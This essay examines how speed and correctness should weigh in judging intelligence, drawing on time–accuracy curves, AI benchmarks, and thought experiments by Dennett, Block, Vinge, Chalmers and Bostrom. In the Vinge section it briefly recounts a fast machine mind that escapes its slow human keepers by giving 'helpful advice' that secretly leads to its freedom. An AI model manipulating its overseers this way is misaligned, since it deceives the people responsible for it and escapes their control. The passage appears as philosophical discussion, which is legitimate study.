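# Speed and quality of conclusions in judging intelligence

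## What is being compared: speed, correctness and settling on an answer

People judge a mind partly by how good its conclusions are and partly by how soon it reaches them. Among humans the two seldom diverge much, because human brains run at broadly similar speeds and human lives last a few decades. Machines and imagined minds don't have these limits. One computer can carry out the same reasoning a million times faster than another, and a program can run for years without printing anything. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have each asked how much speed should count in judging intelligence, and how to judge a system that reasons soundly but very slowly, or that never settles on an answer.

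Suppose one system receives a hard open problem in mathematics and produces a correct proof a hundred years later. Another takes less than a minute to offer a fair guess that the conjecture is probably true, and roughly why. The quick system may never produce a proof, but only it could help someone who needed an opinion that afternoon. An argument over which system is more intelligent soon stalls, because one side is judging them after a minute and the other after a hundred years.

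### The time–accuracy curve

A time–accuracy curve shows what share of a set of questions a system answers correctly within each amount of time. Psychologists have measured such curves for individual people. In *Time-accuracy functions for determining process and person differences*, Kliegl, Mayr and Krampe tested 20 young and 20 old adults over 17 sessions. They measured how long the material in each task had to stay on view for accuracy to reach 75, 87.5 and 100%. Accuracy rose steeply at first and then flattened.

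Computer scientists plot a similar curve for search programs. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, Hoos and Stützle (2013) studied procedures that rely partly on chance and return only correct answers, but take a different amount of time on each run. For each program, they plotted the probability of having found a solution by time t. Their definition of dominance also applies directly here. Let A(t) and B(t) be the shares of questions that systems A and B answer correctly within time t. Then A dominates B if A(t) ≥ B(t) at every t and A(t) > B(t) for at least one t.

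Suppose two hypothetical systems, F (fast) and S (slow), are given the same hundred questions. F has 60 right after a minute and 65 after a few hours, then never improves. S has none right for the first day and 95 from then on. Someone who collects the answers after an hour would prefer F, but after two days they would prefer S. Neither system is ahead at every point, because S overtakes F after one day. The question of which is more intelligent therefore has no answer until someone fixes a time budget (the time a system may use before scoring) or decides how much weight to give each budget.

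A weighting turns the whole curve into one number, the sum of the accuracy at each budget times that budget's weight. This comparison ignores budgets under a minute, where both systems score nothing. If w is the share of the weight on budgets of more than a day, S scores 0.95w, and F scores 0.65w plus between 0.60 and 0.65 times the remaining 1 − w. S scores higher only if w is above roughly two-thirds.

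It is easy to choose w without noticing. Across time budgets from a minute to a week, counting every minute equally puts six-sevenths of the weight after the first day, and S wins by about 0.81 to 0.65. Counting every doubling of the time equally puts only about a fifth of the weight there, and F wins by at least 0.60 to 0.20. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one scale over the other.

In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a weighted score of this kind. They used four budgets, from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, where a token is the word or part of a word that the model writes at each step. They tried equal weights, which approximately measures the area under the curve, then weights proportional to the budget, and then all the weight on the largest budget. They wanted an anytime algorithm, which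 a user can stop at any moment and which gives better answers the longer it runs. F is a modest example, but S doesn't qualify because it has no answer to give if stopped after 23 hours.

The accuracy curves of real models also cross as the token budget grows. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four language models budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but at 4,096 tokens GPT-OSS 20B led all four with 94.9%. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the smallest model led at 512 tokens, while at 4,096 the top two scored 51.0% and 50.0%, a difference chance could easily explain. These models are small by 2026 standards, but one crossing is enough to show that a ranking at one budget need not hold at another.

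The choice of cutoff can therefore decide which system wins. Hoos and Stützle show this with two search programs whose success curves cross at about 120 steps on one logic problem. The early leader levels off at a success rate near 9%, while its rival's rate keeps rising towards 100%. But restarting the early leader from scratch about every 57 steps made it about 24% faster than the rival. A system's curve depends on both its reasoning and its stopping rule, the rule by which a reasoner decides that it has thought enough, so a better rule can change which system wins even when the reasoning stays the same.

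The curve also treats all failures alike, because it counts only correct answers. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One attempt gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032. A third was still working through small primes, and had reached 43, when it hit the 4,096-token limit. At any token budget, every attempt is right, wrong or unfinished, and systems differ in how their failures divide between the last two. Of the ten model configurations tested, the weaker ones mostly failed by answering wrongly, while most of the stronger ones failed mainly by running out of tokens.

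Scoring only the finished answers does not solve the problem, because a system that answers one easy question correctly and leaves the other 99 open would score 100%. Abstention, where a system declines to answer, also needs to be treated separately, because a user can act on "I don't know" but may be harmed by acting on a wrong answer.

### Intelligent, more intelligent, more useful

People who argue about slow and fast minds tend to treat three questions as one: whether a system is intelligent at all, whether it is more intelligent than another, and whether it is more useful.

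Someone can answer yes to the question about intelligence as such without considering speed. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, traces much of the disagreement between existing definitions to whether an agent must handle a task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. The century-long prover passes if eventual success is enough. If success must be immediate, both the prover and a bright child facing a new kind of problem fail, and the paper attributes immediate success on a hard problem to experience rather than intelligence. A time–accuracy curve alone cannot show whether something is intelligent, because a printed table of answers would beat both F and S on the questions it covered, and nobody would call the table intelligent.

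A tester comparing two systems has to choose a time budget, unless one system does better at every budget. Either way, the tester has to decide whether speed is part of the ability being tested. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) contrasts reaction time, where speed is part of the ability, with sorting a series of numbers, where a tester may care only whether the person or machine can do it and should allow enough time. Testers of people similarly distinguish level, the hardest problem a person can solve, from speed. A low score at a single short budget doesn't show whether a system lacks the ability or needed more time. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write data for improving other AI systems, shows how much the time limit can matter. One agent scored 0.184 with 45 minutes per task and 0.541 with 180 minutes, and it improved most on the group of tasks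 where it had done worst.

Another option is to reject a single ranking. *TML-Bench* (2026), which gives data-science agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds, treats producing a fast first attempt and improving it step by step as "different capabilities". Guedes de Souza and Panisson likewise consider it legitimate to measure both the ability to answer given enough tokens and the ability to answer within the budget. That seems right for F and S, because they are good at different things and one overall score hides this.

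Usefulness depends on the person asking. A pocket calculator is more useful than S for adding up a shopping bill, and a flood warning that arrives the day after the flood is useless however well reasoned. Hoos and Stützle separate situations with no time limit, situations with a fixed limit, and situations in which the value of a solution depends on the time taken to find it. They express that value as a function U(t) between 0 and 1, and the other two situations are special cases. Changing the deadline may change which system is more useful without changing either system, so the uselessness of a very late answer is weak evidence about the mind that produced it. A serious reply is that intelligence just is the ability to achieve goals, and that goals have deadlines. Accepting this makes U(t) part of the definition of intelligence and narrows the gap between intelligence and usefulness.

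### Clock time, thinking steps and total computation

"Time" can mean at least three quantities. Elapsed time is the time measured by a clock. The number of thinking steps is the length of the chain of operations that must happen one after another. Total computation is the number of all operations, including those done in parallel.

Suppose a proof needs 1,000 lemmas and each takes an hour. One mathematician needs 1,000 hours. If the lemmas are independent, 1,000 mathematicians can finish in one hour, with the same total work. If each lemma depends on the previous one, the proof still takes 1,000 hours, even with 1,000 mathematicians. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) brings this contrast between "work" and "depth" from complexity theory into machine learning. It cites Amdahl's law, according to which the part of a task that must run in sequence limits the speedup from parallel processing.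 If a tenth of the work is sequential, extra processors can make the whole task at most ten times faster.

Some searches avoid the cap because they depend on luck. Hoos and Stützle found programs whose chance of success at the next step was the same however long they had already searched. For such a program, p copies running separately for time t/p succeed as often as one copy running for time t. A hundred copies cut the clock time a hundredfold without changing the total computation. A parallel system of this kind therefore looks far more intelligent when judged by clock time than when judged by total computation.

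Experimenters often want a unit that does not change with the hardware. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests counting processor instructions, and Hoos and Stützle count search steps. Tests of language models usually count tokens, which is convenient, but Jiang and colleagues note that how a token count relates to computation, waiting time or price depends on the model and the machines that serve it. A model with 70 billion parameters does roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token as a similar one with 8 billion, so equal token budgets allow very different amounts of computation. Steps are also hard to compare across agents, meaning AI systems that work through long tasks using software tools. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which set nine agents to work on 15 research papers, warns that the agents' software logs steps at different levels of detail. *Can AI agents conduct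 open-ended AI research?* (2026) had agents manage separate budgets for tokens, outside computation and time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, so a system can also use much less time than it is allowed.

Elapsed time is generally the right measure for judging usefulness, because deadlines are set in clock time, but counting steps is fairer for judging the quality of reasoning.

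### Four departures from ordinary human thought

The distinction between clock time and steps matters most when comparing a system with a human mind. A system may be slower than a person but sound, so its curve starts late and then climbs high. Such a system is a slow oracle, and S comes close to being one if its five missing answers are unfinished rather than wrong.

A system may instead be faster but no better. A pure speed-up carries out the same thinking steps in less time, which compresses the curve towards zero but leaves its ceiling unchanged. Its value therefore depends on how good the thinking was to begin with. If F ran a thousand times faster, it would reach 60% in 0.06 seconds but still stop at 65%. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at enormous speed illustrates the same point. If S ran a thousand times faster, its day would shrink to about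 86 seconds, and F's lead to less than half a minute. At 1,440 times its original speed, S would dominate F.

Unlike a speed gain, a quality gain means that one system reaches better conclusions than another from the same information in the same time, or reaches conclusions the other never would. Time here has to be counted in steps. If it were measured by the clock, any speed-up would also yield better conclusions in the same time, and so would count as a quality gain.

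The shape of a curve of success rate against time can help show whether two systems differ only in speed. Hoos and Stützle varied how often one search program made random moves. Too many random moves slowed it by the same factor at every success rate, just as slower hardware would. Too few changed the shape of the curve, and the slowdown grew with the success rate required. Similarly, Kliegl and colleagues report that no single slowing factor explained the difference between their old and young adults, because simple and complex tasks needed different factors. A constant factor does not prove that two systems think alike, but a changing one is good evidence that they differ in more than speed.

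Lastly, a system may never settle on an answer. Such an indecisive oracle may stay silent, in which case its curve stays flat at zero. Or it may give an answer and never stop revising it. Its curve may then rise and fall, and an observer who uses the current answer may do quite well without ever knowing whether it is final. From outside, a silent indecisive oracle looks the same as a slow oracle that has not yet answered.

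### Two meanings of "oracle"

The word "oracle" has a technical meaning that could mislead here. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an idealised device that Alan Turing introduced in his 1938 doctoral dissertation. It gives a machine the correct answer to a question in a single step, even when no ordinary program could supply that answer, however long it ran. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

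*Thinking inside the box*, a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Here, "oracle" has this sense, without the assumption of superhuman ability often attached to it. "Turing's oracle" means the idealised device.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

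A thought experiment can change a mind's speed and hold everything else fixed, which no laboratory can do with a person, but it ends in a judgement that readers can reject. Theorems establish what follows from a definition of intelligence, but not whether the definition is good. Everyone agrees that the subjects in studies of people are intelligent, but these studies cover a narrow range of speeds, and a person who takes longer may also be thinking differently. With machines, experimenters can change the computing budget as they please and run the same system again. The results hold for particular models on particular questions, and extending them to minds in general takes further argument.

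## Thought experiments about slow minds

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argued that running the right program can give a machine a mind, but only if the machine runs it fast enough. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who held that running a program could never by itself give a machine a mind. Dennett arrived at the speed condition by imagining brains that compute everything a human brain does, but more slowly.

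### Dennett's argument from speed

Dennett begins with a flat brain. Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884) describes intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic once objected that no such being could exist, because a brain needs dense wiring and even five points on a flat surface cannot all be connected to one another without wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals can take turns at a crossing, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could then have any number of connections, but its signals would spend time waiting.

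Dennett writes that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't make sense of a changing environment in time to look after itself is not practically intelligent, however complex its brain. He adds that only speed relative to the environment counts. If everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent being could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing, but the same being would be helpless in our universe. He also asks whether some patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or merely have very slow brains, and remarks that the condition cripples them either way.

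Dennett then turns to computers. A machine that does one thing at a time can in principle compute whatever a parallel machine can, but perhaps not soon enough to recognise a pattern while it still matters. If molecules inside each neuron do part of the brain's computing, an electronic copy might have to simulate them too, and would then be even slower. Dennett thought the idea of molecular computing very likely hopeless, and his description of computer hardware dates from 1987. But his general point, that the right program is no use if it runs too slowly, doesn't depend on the hardware. His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down incoming missiles. He imagines someone defending the plan by saying that engineers could certainly write the right control software, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. If the software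 had ten minutes to respond (an invented figure), it would take about a week.

Dennett imagines two physical systems running the same program. One, made of beer cans tied together with string, runs about a million times slower. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. Dennett says that we may for this reason call the fast one "literally a mind" and not the slow one. He denies that a mind appears above some critical speed. Slowing down the outside world would have the same effect as speeding up the system, if that made sense.

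At a millionth of normal speed, one second of thought takes eleven and a half days, and one hour takes 114 years. A system that needs a hundred years to prove a conjecture could therefore be running the same program as one that proves it in 53 minutes.

### Questions that keep and questions that expire

Dennett's verdict depends on the job he gives the twins. The slow twin cannot steer a body, because that requires responding to events before they are over. But suppose both twins receive a conjecture in the post. The fast one sends back a proof within the hour, and the slow one sends back the same proof 114 years later. The delay does not make the proof any less valid. A reader given both proofs unsigned and undated could not tell which twin wrote which, so the proofs give no reason to think that one author was more intelligent.

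A defender of Dennett could reply that proving theorems is a small and unusual part of what minds do, and that most thinking serves a creature that has to act. On this view, having a mind depends partly on the surroundings, just as a swimmer who crosses a lake easily may go backwards in a river without swimming any worse. This is a coherent way to use the word "mind", but Dennett weakens it by granting that if AI is a science of the mind, it would hardly matter that real computers ran too slowly to be usable, because researchers could still claim to have "uncovered the essence of mentality". In that case, the slow twin has the essence too and lacks only the ability to keep up. Dennett calls "mind" an honorific in this passage, which suggests that the twins differ less in their thinking than in what we are willing to call them.

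The value of a slow oracle's answer depends on the question. A theorem keeps roughly the same value for centuries, while an instruction to intercept a missile becomes worthless within minutes. Dennett notes that the fastest computers of his day could not simulate the weather accurately in time to make useful predictions. But a correct forecast that arrives too late to help a sailor can still confirm a meteorologist's theory.

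Whether anyone can check the answer also matters. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm fairly easily that 43 × 37 = 1591, but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. If a slow oracle returns only the word "true", people have to trust a machine whose builders died long ago, but if it returns a proof, they can check it as they would the multiplication.

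People can sometimes get an answer from a slow mind in time by asking early. A slow oracle is useless on the day of a missile launch, but years beforehand someone could ask it for the best response to every kind of launch and store the answers. The work still takes as long, but most of it is done before the launch.

### Perfect chess without insight

The slow twin reasons well but slowly, whereas another kind of slow oracle gets every answer right by brute force. Aaronson remarks that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White has a forced win. A simple procedure would settle this by following every possible line of play to its end, marking each final position as a win, a loss or a draw, and then working backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is lost if every move leads to a position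 that is won for the opponent, and otherwise it is drawn. Once the marks reach the opening position, the procedure has found the correct result and a best first move.

Suppose that a chess game lasts about 80 turns, with about 30 legal moves at each turn. There are then 30⁸⁰, or about 10¹¹⁸, lines of play, and a machine examining a billion billion lines per second would need more than 10⁹² years to check them all. It would then play perfect chess, but nothing in the procedure corresponds to seeing why a move is good. The machine has no concept of an exposed king or a trapped bishop, and it examines hopeless lines as thoroughly as promising ones.

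Aaronson gives an even plainer example of search without insight. The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with at most one pigeon in each. Given a logical formula that expresses this for a particular n, the standard programs of the time would try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps grew exponentially with n. There are 10¹¹ ways to assign 11 pigeons to 10 holes, and 10³⁰⁰³ ways to assign 1,001 pigeons to 1,000 holes. A child can settle every case at once by noticing that there are more pigeons than holes. The programs also reach the right answer, but they have to start again whenever n changes.

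The slow twin takes a million times longer over every problem, so hardware that ran a million times faster would remove its handicap. The computation needed for exhaustive chess, however, grows exponentially, multiplying by about 30 with every extra turn. A millionfold speed-up would therefore let the exhaustive player look only about four turns further ahead, since 30⁴ is 810,000.

Aaronson thinks philosophers should pay attention to the difference between polynomial growth (such as n²) and exponential growth (such as 2ⁿ). The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on technology to matter philosophically, while the difference between finite and infinite is too crude, because it ignores how much harder it can be to find a solution than to check one. The polynomial-exponential distinction avoids both problems. Aaronson applies it to the old complaint that evolution is as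 unlikely as a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. A tornado would eventually assemble one, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Knowing that a process would eventually succeed therefore tells us very little about how good it is.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of the formal definition of intelligence they proposed in *Universal Intelligence*, so the exhaustive player's slowness does not lower its score on their measure.

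Aaronson's discussion of prime numbers suggests that owning such a program is not the same as knowing how to play perfect chess. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which would fill about 30,000 pages. Nobody would call "the first prime larger than that one" a known prime, even though it exists and a simple program is guaranteed to find it within a number of steps that we can bound in advance. Aaronson's explanation is that we can quickly write out the digits of the record holder but have no comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. Similarly, someone running the chess program has a method guaranteed to find a perfect move, but does not know the move until the search finishes.

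### Block's machine and what its size shows

If the exhaustive search finished, someone could store its results in a table and play perfect chess immediately. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table of this kind for conversation to attack the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. That idea is close to the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

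In Block's story, programmers list every conversation that could be typed within an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. It repeats this after each remark, using only conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He compares the machine with Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other, so the skill is theirs.

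Dennett's demand for speed would not rule this machine out. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out that the machine's size is exponential but its search time is not. The machine might even have to slow down, since McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that the table must store pauses as well as words. A judge who asks Aunt Bertha to add 347 and 702, and then to divide 40,803 by 203, will expect the division to take her longer.

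Block puts the number of sensible 20-word sentences at 10¹⁵, a figure he calls arbitrary, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argues that this doesn't matter because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim whether or not anyone could build it.

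At a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested a different response, that intelligence could be the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replies that if a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail the condition too, since human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough for practical purposes. If postponing it is enough, some efficient version of Block's machine may pass. He adds that a condition on internal processing already concedes his main point. His reply also limits what the chess example can show. Exponential growth in the computation a method needs is a sign of missing insight, but a person who handles ordinary problems well and fails on enormous ones is still intelligent.

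Shieber tries to show that a judge could detect the lookup table by conversation alone. He compares repeated Turing Tests with throwing darts at random at a board. If 75 of 100 darts hit the red area, it very probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, a system able to handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would have less than a 1 in 500 chance of doing well in at least 75 of 100 random tests. With 1,000 tests and the same pass rate, the chance falls to about 1 in 10²⁷. A system that passes can therefore handle an enormous range of conversations that nobody has tried. A machine relying on memory would need to store replies for all of them, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. At about one bit of information per character of English, conversations of roughly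 670 characters, or 140 words, would exhaust that capacity, so less than a minute of talk would expose a table the size of the universe. Even if his estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 800 words would be enough.

Shieber's argument works against any table that could exist in our universe. He accepts that Block's machine is still logically possible. He claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other objection to the Turing Test succeeds. His argument also uses a system's size as evidence of how it produces answers, since a system small enough to exist has no room to store them all and must be working at least some of them out.

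According to Aaronson, some of Searle's critics go further and say that a compact program able to pass the test would need concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning, because nothing else could explain how so small a program does so much. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a program could be sentient because the computational resources it needs grow slowly. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) takes a firmer position, dismissing code that mostly "computes" rather than "solves" as irrelevant to the philosophy of mind.

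McDermott challenges the intuition that the table is stupid. Suppose a computer program really did reproduce Aunt Bertha's thinking. In one hour it could pass through only finitely many states, so an automatic procedure could in principle expand it into a tree containing its reply to every possible series of remarks. McDermott argues that this tree would be an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence and a shorter lifespan. An astronomical size would therefore not show that intelligence was missing, because the size could come from rewriting an intelligent program. Block would disagree, since he thinks such simple processing is unintelligent wherever the table came from. McDermott is right that size alone cannot decide this, but it seems more natural to say that the intelligence went into constructing the tree, and that little remains to be done when someone consults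 it.

Other replies to Block don't rely on the resources his machine would need. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The need for an astronomical amount of computation or time therefore shows that nobody can build a system, and can suggest that its method ignores the structure of the problem, but it does not by itself show that the system lacks intelligence. The slow twin is the clearest example, because slowing it down by any factor would not change any step of its reasoning.

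### Would people have got there in the same time?

Even a slow oracle with no insight might tell us something we would not otherwise have known. One way to decide whether it offers a real gain is to ask whether people would have reached the answer in the time the oracle took to give it. The relevant people are those who would work on the question if the oracle did not exist, with whatever tools they would then have.

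Fermat's Last Theorem is a good illustration because we know how long people took to prove it. Pierre de Fermat stated it in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Imagine that Fermat had put the question to two slow oracles. The first takes 100 years and delivers a correct proof in 1737. Fermat doesn't live to see it, but the oracle passes because mathematicians have the theorem 257 years earlier than they otherwise would. The second takes 400 years and fails because its proof arrives in 2037, more than four decades after Wiles's. Its proof may be just as good as the first oracle's, and the two may even be running the same program.

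The second oracle's proof would still be a discovery if it were short enough to fit in the margin of Fermat's book, where he claimed there was no room for his own. But the oracle would then be answering a different question, whether a short proof exists, which people have not settled. We have to apply the criterion to a specific question, because the same oracle can pass or fail if the question is vague.

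The comparison also depends on what people would have done without the oracle, which nobody knows for an open problem. In 1637 no one could have said whether a hundred-year oracle was worth waiting for. The oracle could also deliver the answer early and still leave mathematics worse off. Mathematicians who expect an answer in 1737 may stop working on the problem, and the failed attempts on Fermat's theorem produced a good deal of useful mathematics.

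A more serious problem is that the criterion does not distinguish speed from quality. A pocket calculator passes easily, because nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers in a hundredth of a second. The hundred-year oracle might be taking the same steps as the human mathematicians, but about three and a half times faster. Counting steps instead of years would show whether its reasoning was better. The exhaustive chess player does badly on that measure, because people who could take 10¹¹⁸ steps could carry out the same search. The criterion cannot be used to judge the player by time, because nobody can say what people would achieve in 10⁹² years.

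The criterion is therefore a reasonable test of whether an oracle adds to what people know, but a poor test of how intelligent it is. By this criterion, a slow copy of an ordinary mathematician is a disappointing oracle because someone equally talented could finish an hour's work 114 years before the copy did. Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence excludes such cases by requiring the system to be at least as fast as a human mind.

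### How these cases help and how they mislead

Cases like Dennett's missile-defence program help to separate ability from usefulness. Slow minds can also be used to test definitions of intelligence. The exhaustive chess player counts as intelligent under a definition that considers only correct answers, while the slow twin does not under one that requires an answer in real time. A reader who finds either result absurd has a reason to doubt the definition that produced it.

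Thought experiments about slow minds mislead when they change more than speed. Dennett's slow twin is made of beer cans and string, and many people would refuse to call beer cans a mind at any speed. A fairer test would use two identical computers, one running a million times slower than the other. But the slow one would still receive a million times more new information during each step of its thinking, and its parts would have to last more than a century to complete an hour's thought. Block warns that intuitions about creatures operated by tiny people inside them are too easy to manipulate to support an argument on their own. He cites the philosopher William Lycan's point that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a human brain would also see nothing that looked like thought. Someone watching a slow machine take one step a day could make the same mistake of concluding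 that it isn't thinking because no single step looks like thought.

A thought experiment can also leave its deadline unstated. Dennett states his, which comes from a body's need to respond to the world around it. Stories about a machine that "eventually" finds the answer usually don't give a deadline, and readers assume one based on their own lives. The Turing Test similarly assumes conversation at a human pace. At the slow twin's speed, a one-hour test would last more than a century, so no judge would live long enough to finish it. Block points out that people have similar limits, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A judge who thought a million times faster than we do would experience each second of our hesitation as eleven and a half days, and by Dennett's reasoning could refuse to call us minds.

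## Thought experiments about fast minds

If slowing a mind down leaves its reasoning intact, speeding it up should not improve the reasoning either. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog whose mind ran fast enough to live through a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight. He evidently expected that it would not, though he added that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

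### Vinge's dog

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman machine. He called a mind of human ability running on faster hardware weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would have more than extra speed, although he found it hard to say what. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was only about the weak kind.

Even the weak kind of superhuman intelligence, which thinks faster than people but no better, could be formidable. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, with limited access to outside data. Over a few years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years of planning would take the masters about five minutes. The prisoner need not reason any better than they do, because ten years of work will usually produce a better plan than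 five minutes will.

Vinge's dog has as much time as the prisoner, but most people share his intuition that its thousand years, which would pass in just under nine hours at a millionfold speed-up, would produce no human insight. However, the sped-up dog presumably still has an ordinary dog's memory and nobody to learn from. People also depend on what earlier generations worked out and wrote down, so a human mind that grew up alone, without language, might have little to show for its thousand years either. Real dogs don't settle the matter. Hundreds of millions of them are alive today, so together they live through far more than a thousand years every day without producing such insight, but each dies young and passes on very little of what it has learned. The example makes it plausible that a mind can lack something that speed won't supply, but it doesn't identify what the dog lacks.

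### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so a system that gets faster "with no other relevant changes" does not become more intelligent. He makes this assumption to set up his argument and does not defend it separately.

Chalmers distinguishes two runaway processes. In an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine that is better than people at designing machines builds an even better designer, which does the same in turn. In a speed explosion, machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. Chalmers points out that either could in principle happen without the other.

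Chalmers traces the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quotes a short version of the argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on AI risk, published in 1996. In this scenario, computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and machines as good as human researchers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers then supposes that each generation is also 10% more intelligent, which assumes a scale on which that percentage has a meaning. After ten generations, with about a day and a half of the four years left, the machines would be 1,024 times faster but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. He accepts that the laws of physics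 would stop the process at some point.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that every doubling of speed takes the same amount of thinking. If each doubling needed 1.5 times as much thought as the last, the infinite series of doublings would take eight years instead of four. If each needed twice as much, the extra speed would only offset the extra work, and speed would keep doubling every two years. If each needed more than twice as much, each doubling would take longer than the last. Delays that faster thinking cannot shorten would also limit the pace. If a factory needed six months to build each new generation of chips, speed could double at most twice a year. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

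A speed explosion also has to start from minds that can design processors. Vinge's dogs could not start one however fast they thought, so even a process that is only about speed needs a certain quality of thought to begin.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. The EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* summarises his definition of the speed form as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes the collective form as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the quality form as a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively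 much more intelligent".

Bostrom's simplest example of the speed form is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Vinge's dog would live its thousand years in about nine hours at that same speed, so Bostrom and Vinge have very different expectations only because they start with different minds.

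To the emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a human mind, a friend's falling teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement, read some papers and take a nap. That is an overestimate for a fall of one metre, which takes under half a second and would feel like an hour and a quarter. If the replacement arrived the next day, the wait would feel like 27 years. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, mentions that a fast mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world, where events could keep pace with it.

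The collective form relies on dividing up the work. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, one person thinking and acting ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only slightly faster than one. Groups also spend time communicating. The summary therefore suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. It mentions a group's variety of knowledge as a possible exception, but suggests that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times.

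Readers of the summary argued about whether more thinkers produce proportionally more discoveries. One used four lists of significant advances to claim that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. This count is weak evidence, since it was made informally in an online discussion. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, and said each publishable experiment had to be much more elaborate than the one before. If that experience is typical, a fast mind would also find that each discovery takes more thinking than the last, and Yudkowsky's series slows down under that condition.

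Bostrom's quality form of superintelligence requires a minimum speed, which excludes slow oracles. A machine that proved theorems no human could ever prove, but took a century over each, would count as neither a speed nor a quality superintelligence. Moving the same program to hardware a million times faster would make it a quality superintelligence, even though every step of its reasoning stayed the same. Bostrom has good reason to care about speed in a book about how machines might affect the world, but a definition that combines speed with better reasoning does not isolate what the dog is missing. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues more generally that the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is how little attention he gives to the nature of intelligence.

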